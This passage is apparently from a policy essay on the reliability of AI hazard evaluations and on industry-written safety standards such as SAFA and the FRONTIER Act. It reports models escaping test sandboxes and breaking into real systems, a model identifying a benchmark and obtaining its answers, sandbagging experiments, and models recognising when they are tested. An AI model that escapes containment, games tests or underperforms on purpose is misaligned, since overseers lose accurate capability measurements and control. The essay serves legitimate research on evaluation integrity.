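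The FrontierMath case also shows an advantage of shared tests. Many people used FrontierMath, Epoch AI published the error rate, and one correction fixed the problem for everyone. A company's private test could have just as many errors without outsiders finding out. Digital Applied mentions high error rates in other tests, including some for coding, so FrontierMath may be unusual mainly in how openly its maker corrected it.

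### One vendor, four developers

In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during hacking tests that involved the same outside firm, Irregular. The test environment had internet access when it should not have. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular describing the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed Google's incident was part of the same issue.

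These containment failures show that a single supplier's mistake can affect four of the largest developers. They don't show that any test missed a dangerous capability, and if anything the models clearly displayed their hacking ability. But a different mistake in the same setup, such as a broken tool that kept models from finishing an attack, could have lowered all four companies' scores. That would be harder to notice than a break-in, because there would be no victim to complain and the low scores would look like good news.

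Even the break-ins were slow to become public. Google's happened in May, but Irregular did not tell the developers until late July. The four companies then disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, so they at first looked unrelated to the public. Irregular would not tell Martin whether other clients were affected.

A shared vendor can at least fix a problem once and warn all its customers, provided it knows which tests were affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether their tests ran on a setup that turned out to be faulty. A standard could require vendors to keep the necessary records without requiring anyone to use a particular test.

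Using more vendors would limit how far one mistake spreads, but it would not prevent similar mistakes elsewhere. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, OpenAI also described an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a hacking evaluation. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. Separate organizations thus had trouble containing models in the same kind of test, though SC Media rightly warns against treating the OpenAI escape and the Irregular incidents as one story, since their technical causes were different.

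### Separate tests are not automatically independent

Software engineers have long known that separate authors can make the same mistakes. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an anti-missile system from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

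Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the researchers' statistics imply about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all occurred at both universities. Some were mistakes that many people might make. For instance, more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases to check when deciding whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met will get them wrong in the same way.

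Knight and Leveson cautioned that their experiment used one fairly small program and that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they responded that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found much the same thing. The agents used models from several companies and wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed the initial screening failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

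Ron and colleagues also found that combining programs helps even when their failures are not fully independent. When they let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. So a second or third safety test is probably worth having even if it shares some flaws with the first. But because of those shared flaws, multiplying the tests' miss rates does not show that the remaining risk is negligible.

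It would also be hard to prove that safety tests are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To measure how often two tests miss the same danger, AI testers would also need many models they already knew to be dangerous.

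The threat model is the closest equivalent in AI testing to the students' specification. If five developers all assume that the attacker is a novice, they may write separate tests that all fail to cover a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. A standard that required every developer to use the same threat model could create this kind of shared blind spot even if each developer wrote its own tests.

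Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which all their backup systems could fail together, then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. Assessors could similarly choose tests with different weaknesses. A second written virology exam would probably share many of the first one's flaws, including its inability to measure laboratory skill. A trial in which people do the laboratory work is slower and more expensive, but it could catch what both exams miss.

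## The case against known tests: developers and models adapt to them

Even a sound test can stop working once developers know its contents and lose money from a bad result. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Hazard tests rely on the pattern that models with low scores are usually less dangerous. If a low score lets a company release its model, the company has a reason to get that score in the cheapest way it can.

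### Four ways the score and the danger can separate

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the problem into four forms, each of which can occur in an assessment:

- In the regressional form, a score contains luck as well as ability, so choosing by score also chooses for luck. A developer that releases the lowest-scoring of ten versions of a model gets one that is partly less capable and partly just had a bad day on the test.
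- In the extremal form, a pattern that holds for ordinary cases fails at the extremes. Ordinary models that do badly on virology questions tend to be weak at biology in general. A developer that pushes the score down to the level of guessing may create a model that fails those questions and is good at everything else.
- In the causal form, someone changes the score without changing what it was supposed to measure. A developer could train a model to refuse questions worded like those in the test, and a person who words the request differently would still get help.
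- In the adversarial form, someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly invented story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, until people began breeding cobras for the reward. In an assessment, the exploiter could be the developer, or the model itself if it sandbags.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which a model actively manipulates the measure, because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do so. It is harder to assume this of newer models.

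### A low score is easier to produce than a high one

Lower scores are better on hazard tests, unlike on ordinary benchmarks. Even researchers with no product to sell treat a low score as success when they try to make models forget dangerous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, counts lower scores as better on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

A developer can lower a model's score just by putting less effort into the test, but raising it requires a better model or access to the answers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or more training. For example, other researchers later got far higher scores on Meta's hacking tests.

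### How much of a low score is real?

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Their true ability averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds a random error with the same standard deviation. Ability and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 38, or 22 points below the mean. Ability and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average only half of this gap, 11 points, is a real reduction in danger. The version that scored 38 therefore has a true ability of about 49. If the capability threshold is 45, this version has about a 70% chance of being above it, even though the developer has reported its score accurately.

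In general, the share of the reduction that is real equals the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. With a more precise test, where the error variance is a quarter of the ability variance, 80% of the reduction would be real.

The chosen version would score about 49 on average on a second test with unrelated errors, which would reveal the problem. Running the same test again might not reveal it, because part of the error comes from which questions the test includes, and that part stays the same every time. This is one reason a fixed test is easy to exploit unintentionally.

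In this example, the lowest-scoring version is still the safest choice on average, but it is less safe than it looks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, better scores can go with worse results among the most extreme scores. Hazard tests can have errors of this size, since a version that refuses every question may score zero however much it knows.

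### Contamination

Contamination tends to cause false alarms on hazard tests, and a model can now cause it by finding the answers itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model, while working on the web research test BrowseComp, inferred that it was being tested, identified the test and obtained the answers.

In one set of runs, Anthropic found 11 cases where the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. When the company removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. But a model that can find the answers to a test could presumably also use them to fail it convincingly.

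### Training against the test

A developer that knows what a test covers can also train its model to do badly on exactly that material, which might change little else about the model. For example, WMDP's questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered a small open model's score on the WMDP hacking questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method redirects the model's internal signals while it runs but doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the knowledge was presumably still available to anyone who could turn the method off.

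The questions may also be a poor match for the material a developer removes. WMDP comes with a collection of texts for models to forget, and *SHRED* (2026) checked whether these texts contained any keyword from each correct answer. They did for only 46.1% of the hacking questions. They did for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of those matches were coincidental. A model could forget all these texts and still answer many of the questions, or fail the questions without forgetting much.

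### Refusals counted as inability

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three laboratory biology tasks, ten times each. One task measured whether a model could get DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused this task every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rarely or never refused, scored 0.78, while human experts averaged 0.22.

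Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the scores, so the three models have no result for this task. Counting refusals as failures would have given all three a score of zero, well below the experts. That would be misleading, because on the other two tasks the models scored between 0.70 and 1.00 when they did not refuse, while the experts averaged 0.33 and 0.20.

Refusals depend heavily on company policy. Compliance with dangerous biology requests varied by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models in *BioTIER*. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) traced most refusals in its tests to filters that providers run around the model. These filters seemed to react more to a request's wording than to its risk. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models, found that models with similar refusal rates could differ in biological ability. A model could therefore become more capable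 without its refusal rate changing.

Refusals give the public some protection, so an assessment should record them, but separately from ability. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of the problem, if the developer makes one and lets outside testers use it.

### Sandbagging

Models can underperform on request. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which leading models did badly on dangerous capability tests while keeping their general performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a general knowledge test and were then told to aim for specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such instructions, so the problem may grow as models improve.

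Small models can be clumsy at sandbagging. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to do it, the model chose option E or F more than half the time, a pattern a tester could notice.

A more careful attempt at sandbagging is much harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams, led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team secretly trained two of five models to underperform on some tests, and the other had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging.

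The detecting team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two correctly, but it found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. Training on examples from other tests did not work.

Sandbagging may be easier to remove than to prove. An assessor could train every model on an example of a correct answer before testing it, without accusing anyone. However, outside testers often can't train the model. Models that weren't sandbagging also sometimes improved after this training, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart add that the approach fails for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody can write the correct example.

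The contest used only a few models, which people had trained to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags without such training could be easier or harder to catch. The evidence that models do so comes from artificial scenarios, and nobody has shown that a released model passed a real hazard assessment by sandbagging.

### Evaluation awareness

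A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to detect when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

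These scores are somewhat uncertain. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. How test-like a transcript seemed also depended partly on which model had written it. Finally, Li and colleagues asked the question directly, whereas a model in a real assessment would have to think of it unprompted.

Model outputs sometimes mention that the model may be undergoing a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. They also cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to being evaluated in up to a third of its runs of scheming tests.

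But a model's written output can be a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%, but when the testers asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six open models and found that all of them represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently.

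A model can recognize a test without its result changing. Most experiments on the effects of this awareness concern behavior, such as whether a model acts deceptively. In these experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested can change the behavior, though not always in the same direction. A model that thinks it is in a harmless simulation may behave worse. In an ability test, awareness leads the test to miss an ability only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Developers can't rule that out just by reading the model's reasoning.

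### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The clearest record of a standard test losing its value comes from programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives models real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects and checks their fixes with automatic tests. Many of its tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 published 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began reporting scores on it with nearly every major model release. OpenAI also uses progress in programming to track risks under its safety policy.

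By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the test explained the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each problem and that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Most of the flawed problems had automatic tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

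That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If solving those required inside knowledge of the test, a model without it could score at most about 84%, so the leading models were already near that limit.

Some models seemed to have seen the problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Faulty tests lowered scores, while exposure during training raised them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

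OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and another by human engineers found 249.

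*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

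### What this history means for hazard tests

Hazard tests could well have similar flaws, since repeated expert review did not keep flaws out of either programming test. They could also stop being useful as quickly if developers use them as widely. But the programming problems came from public code that developers routinely train on, while specialists write many hazard tests privately, so models are less likely to have seen the answers to those.

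It is more worrying that developers have less incentive to look for faults in hazard tests than in programming tests. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after scores began to rise more slowly, which is unwelcome for a company that wants to show progress. If scores on a hazard test rose more slowly or fell, the developer would be relieved and might never look for a fault. A hazard test that no longer measures capability accurately could therefore stay in use much longer than a programming test with the same fault.

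### Can adapting to a test make a model safer?

Supporters of common tests can reply that adaptation is sometimes what a regulator wants. If a test covers enough of the skills needed for an attack, the easiest way to lower the score may be to remove those skills. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers some support. It reports that training a finished model to forget usually fails to remove knowledge deeply, and it filters dangerous material out of the training data instead. The work used stand-ins for biological weapons knowledge, so it does not show that filtering would stop a real attacker.

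The strength of this reply depends on how broad the test is. Removing all knowledge of virology would make a model much less useful to vaccine researchers, so a company will usually prefer the narrowest change that lowers the model's score. An assessor could check for this with unseen tasks that require the same skill in another form. If only the score on the familiar test has fallen, the company has mostly trained against the test.

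### Private tests are even easier to adapt to

The other reply is that developers already adapt to their own tests. A company that writes its own test knows every question, can run the test on each new version of its model, and can replace it if the results become inconvenient, without outsiders knowing. Anthropic claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that contamination and Goodhart's law pose little significant risk to its assessment of the model's behavior. That may be true, but outsiders would need detailed training records to check it.

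This seems right to me as a reply to anyone who would leave testing to developers.

Publishing a common test adds problems of its own. The questions and answers spread online and end up in training data, even at honest developers. Companies can also copy each other's methods for training models to score lower, and they have more reason to use them if the law makes release depend on the result. Keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly would limit these problems, though both have drawbacks.

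Some defenses work no matter who wrote the questions. An assessor can report refusals separately, train the model on a correct example before testing it, and retest the chosen version on tasks the developer has never seen. A company that uses only its own tests has little reason to do any of this unless a rule requires it.

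## The case against industry-written standards: incumbents and smaller developers

In the United States, the companies currently most likely to write rules requiring better testing are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would themselves be covered by the rules. Critics of industry-written standards worry mainly that the companies will be too lenient with themselves and that they will make the rules too expensive for smaller competitors. One standard could do both, for instance by requiring a costly test that every large developer's model already passes.

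### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies originally wanted a body under federal oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis proposed one in the summer of 2026, modeled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under government supervision. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

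On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December. In mid-November OpenAI was still saying that no standards existed for outside assessors who work inside a company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

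According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does some of this testing. Some members think CAISI has too few resources and want to supplement its tests. Since CAISI has no permanent leader, SAFA's tests could become the main ones even if nobody planned it.

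FINRA generally needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, to change its rules. Under the current plan, nobody would have that power over SAFA. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are still unclear, so it might have no way to punish a company that broke its rules.

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, will probably be outside the first round of assessments. SAFA could include them later if their models become capable enough, and it would choose the benchmarks for measuring that capability. Until then they would avoid the cost of assessment, but they might have no say in rules they later have to follow.

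Some people doubt that SAFA will do much. One person who has been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem. If that is right, SAFA would be too weak to protect the public or to hurt anyone's competitors.

### How a company can shape the rules in its favor

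The definition of a covered model determines who has to follow a standard. A company can gain from a wide definition that covers its competitors, or from a narrow one that leaves out its own products. For example, if a standard covered only models sold to the public, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months without testing it.

A requirement can also exclude competitors without naming them. According to BetaKit, the signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to shut down their systems when things go wrong. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models for download, signed anyway, so it presumably interprets the promise more narrowly.

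Companies can also write their own methods into a standard. If SAFA adopted Anthropic's harness for virology questions, Anthropic would have nothing to change and would already know how its models score. Its competitors would have to rebuild their tests and might get different results from the same models. Anthropic could recommend its harness sincerely, because it knows that harness best.

Those who supply the experts and tools also influence the standards. Few people have run these assessments, and many of those who have are close to the large developers. According to 李, the candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some people on the list of candidates for SAFA's senior posts had not yet heard from the organizers. A body without such experts would write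 worse standards, but Christiano, if appointed, would help set rules for OpenAI while sitting on the board of the foundation that controls it. Whoever maintains a shared harness also has a lot of influence over what it can measure.

An evaluator that a developer pays and can replace has a reason to avoid conclusions the developer dislikes. It can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing a narrower question or describing an ambiguous result more gently.

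A developer can also influence evaluators by controlling what they see. OpenAI's embedded assessors come from four outside organizations, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. These limits are not evidence that any assessor has softened a finding.

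### The same cost weighs more on a small company

The last mechanism is raising competitors' fixed costs. Suppose an assessment costs $5 million regardless of the developer's size. That is 10% of revenue for a developer earning $50 million a year and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The large developer could benefit from a rule that costs it money if it hurts its competitors much more.

The large developer would gain little by driving out a company that small. If the small developer closed and the large one won a quarter of its customers, the large one's sales would rise by $12.5 million. Even if all of that were profit, the large developer would be only $7.5 million ahead after paying for its own assessment, which is 0.015% of its $50 billion revenue.

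Price competition matters far more. If cheaper competitors force the large developer to cut its prices by 1% and it sells the same amount as before, it loses $500 million a year. The large developer therefore has the strongest financial motive to exclude competitors that offer nearly the same product for much less, even if those competitors earn very little.

The 10% figure probably overstates the burden on a typical AI startup, because startups often spend investors' money long before they earn much. A developer that earns $50 million but spends $1 billion on AI would pay only 0.5% of its spending for the assessment. Delay could be a bigger problem, since a company with a single product may have nothing else to sell while it waits for approval.

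### The charge of a "safety cartel"

Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because they spend huge sums on models while cheaper alternatives improve. He accepts that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but he does not want governments to let these companies "form a safety cartel". He prefers public rules like the EU's AI Act, which at least involve people outside the largest companies. According to Stan, Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

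Open models are a real commercial threat to the leading American companies. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that they were only a little over four months behind the best closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies' calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

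But the timing is weak evidence of motive, because the calls to slow down also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Concern about safety alone or money alone could have led a company to make the same call that month. Von Thun and Loke allege a motive, but neither shows that a safety rule has yet pushed out a competitor.

Some developers of open models also disagree with the large American companies about what makes AI safe. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral. If he is right, a standard that discouraged open release would reduce security as well as competition. His argument works better for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own software, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop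 than a software update. Assessment before release is more important for open models because outsiders can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

A developer's size does not reliably predict its attitude to common standards. Cohere and Mistral signed the Paris Declaration, while the much larger Google and Meta did not. The public opposition to a government-backed regulator in the United States came from Meta and Nvidia, two of the largest companies in the world.

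### Do the rules need the largest developers' experience?

Only a few companies have built and tested the most capable models, so a committee without them could easily write tests that don't work. This is a good reason to consult the large developers, but they don't need to control the committee. SecureBio makes the Virology Capabilities Test, and METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also have testing experience. Large developers could contribute data and criticism while other people cast most of the votes. Hassabis's proposal would have given independent members a majority on the board.

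The cost to smaller companies has a simpler remedy, which is to exempt them.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a detailed example of how exemptions could work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

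The bill as introduced has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those that also have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
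| Very large frontier developer | Those that also have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin said the bill covers only the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models and leaves out startups. The bill's thresholds are largely consistent with his claim. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $50 million a year, would meet the middle tier's revenue condition by earning $150 million over three years, but it would enter the tier only after spending $1 billion on AI. Three yearly audits at $5 million each would cost at most 1.5% of its AI spending.

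But a company must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI before selling anything would remain in the lowest tier, unless it belonged to a corporate group with enough revenue. Companies in that tier must publish the results of certain risk assessments if they conduct them, but the bill doesn't require them to conduct any.

Revenue and spending indicate whether a company can afford an assessment, but not how dangerous its model is. If open models are about four months behind the leaders, a developer with a much smaller budget could soon match a dangerous capability that a very large developer had to assess. An exemption for small companies could therefore leave models with the same capability unassessed. One compromise would be to give every frontier model a cheap screening test and require the expensive assessment only for those that score high.

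The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would stop large developers from persuading the agency to extend the rules to smaller competitors. But if new training methods produced dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring them under the law.

The bill does not name any tests. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this a strength because methods change quickly. Leaving them out also makes it harder for a company to get its own test into the law. But industry standards could acquire legal force indirectly, because a large developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry approaches. If SAFA's standards became widely accepted, a developer that ignored them could struggle to defend that choice to an auditor,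 even though no government had written or approved the standards.

### The November revision

The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

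The revision limits what companies could gain by influencing the federal rules, because California or New York could still demand more. Under the original version, persuading one agency to adopt weak requirements would have protected companies from stronger state requirements in all three areas. Nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is stricter, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

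A developer might then have to follow several sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fixed compliance costs support his argument in general, since they take up a larger share of a small company's budget. But CCIA's members include some of the largest technology companies, and his examples included age checks on websites, which affect far more small companies than frontier testing does.

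### Who would pay the verifiers?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The sponsors included several protections against dependence:

- A verifier must disclose its funding and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before it gets a license.
- It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first.
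- The government can order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.
- A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would also report every year on how many verifiers there are, their capacity, any barriers to new ones, and their independence from the industry. For the yearly compliance audits, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

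These protections are useful, but the bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. Each verifier would also have very few customers. If six companies were in the top tier and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would have two customers, and losing one could cost it half its income from this work. Regulators could address this by limiting how often developers may switch.

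Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensing model, argues that competition will lead verifiers to improve their methods, whereas a law that fixed one method would fall behind. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations. Competition may improve accuracy if the government rewards accuracy, but if developers choose the verifiers, the verifiers may compete to please them.

Fathom also describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. Yet the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The main penalty for careless work would therefore be the loss of a license, which the government could impose only if it noticed the carelessness.

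The best evidence that this kind of dependence matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

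The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than rechecking a judgment about biological weapons. Still, the experiment changed what auditors reported, and nobody has yet shown a similar effect for the AI evaluators. SAFA or a government could copy the design by collecting fees from developers and assigning the assessors itself.

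### Have earlier rules entrenched large companies?

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the most studied comparison. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites that used outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these companies for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop the smaller companies, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the others.

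The overall increase disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising services. A separate study of Google's app store, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found that the law caused about a third of available apps to exit and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Together, these studies are good evidence that a rule can favor large companies or discourage new products, at least for a while.

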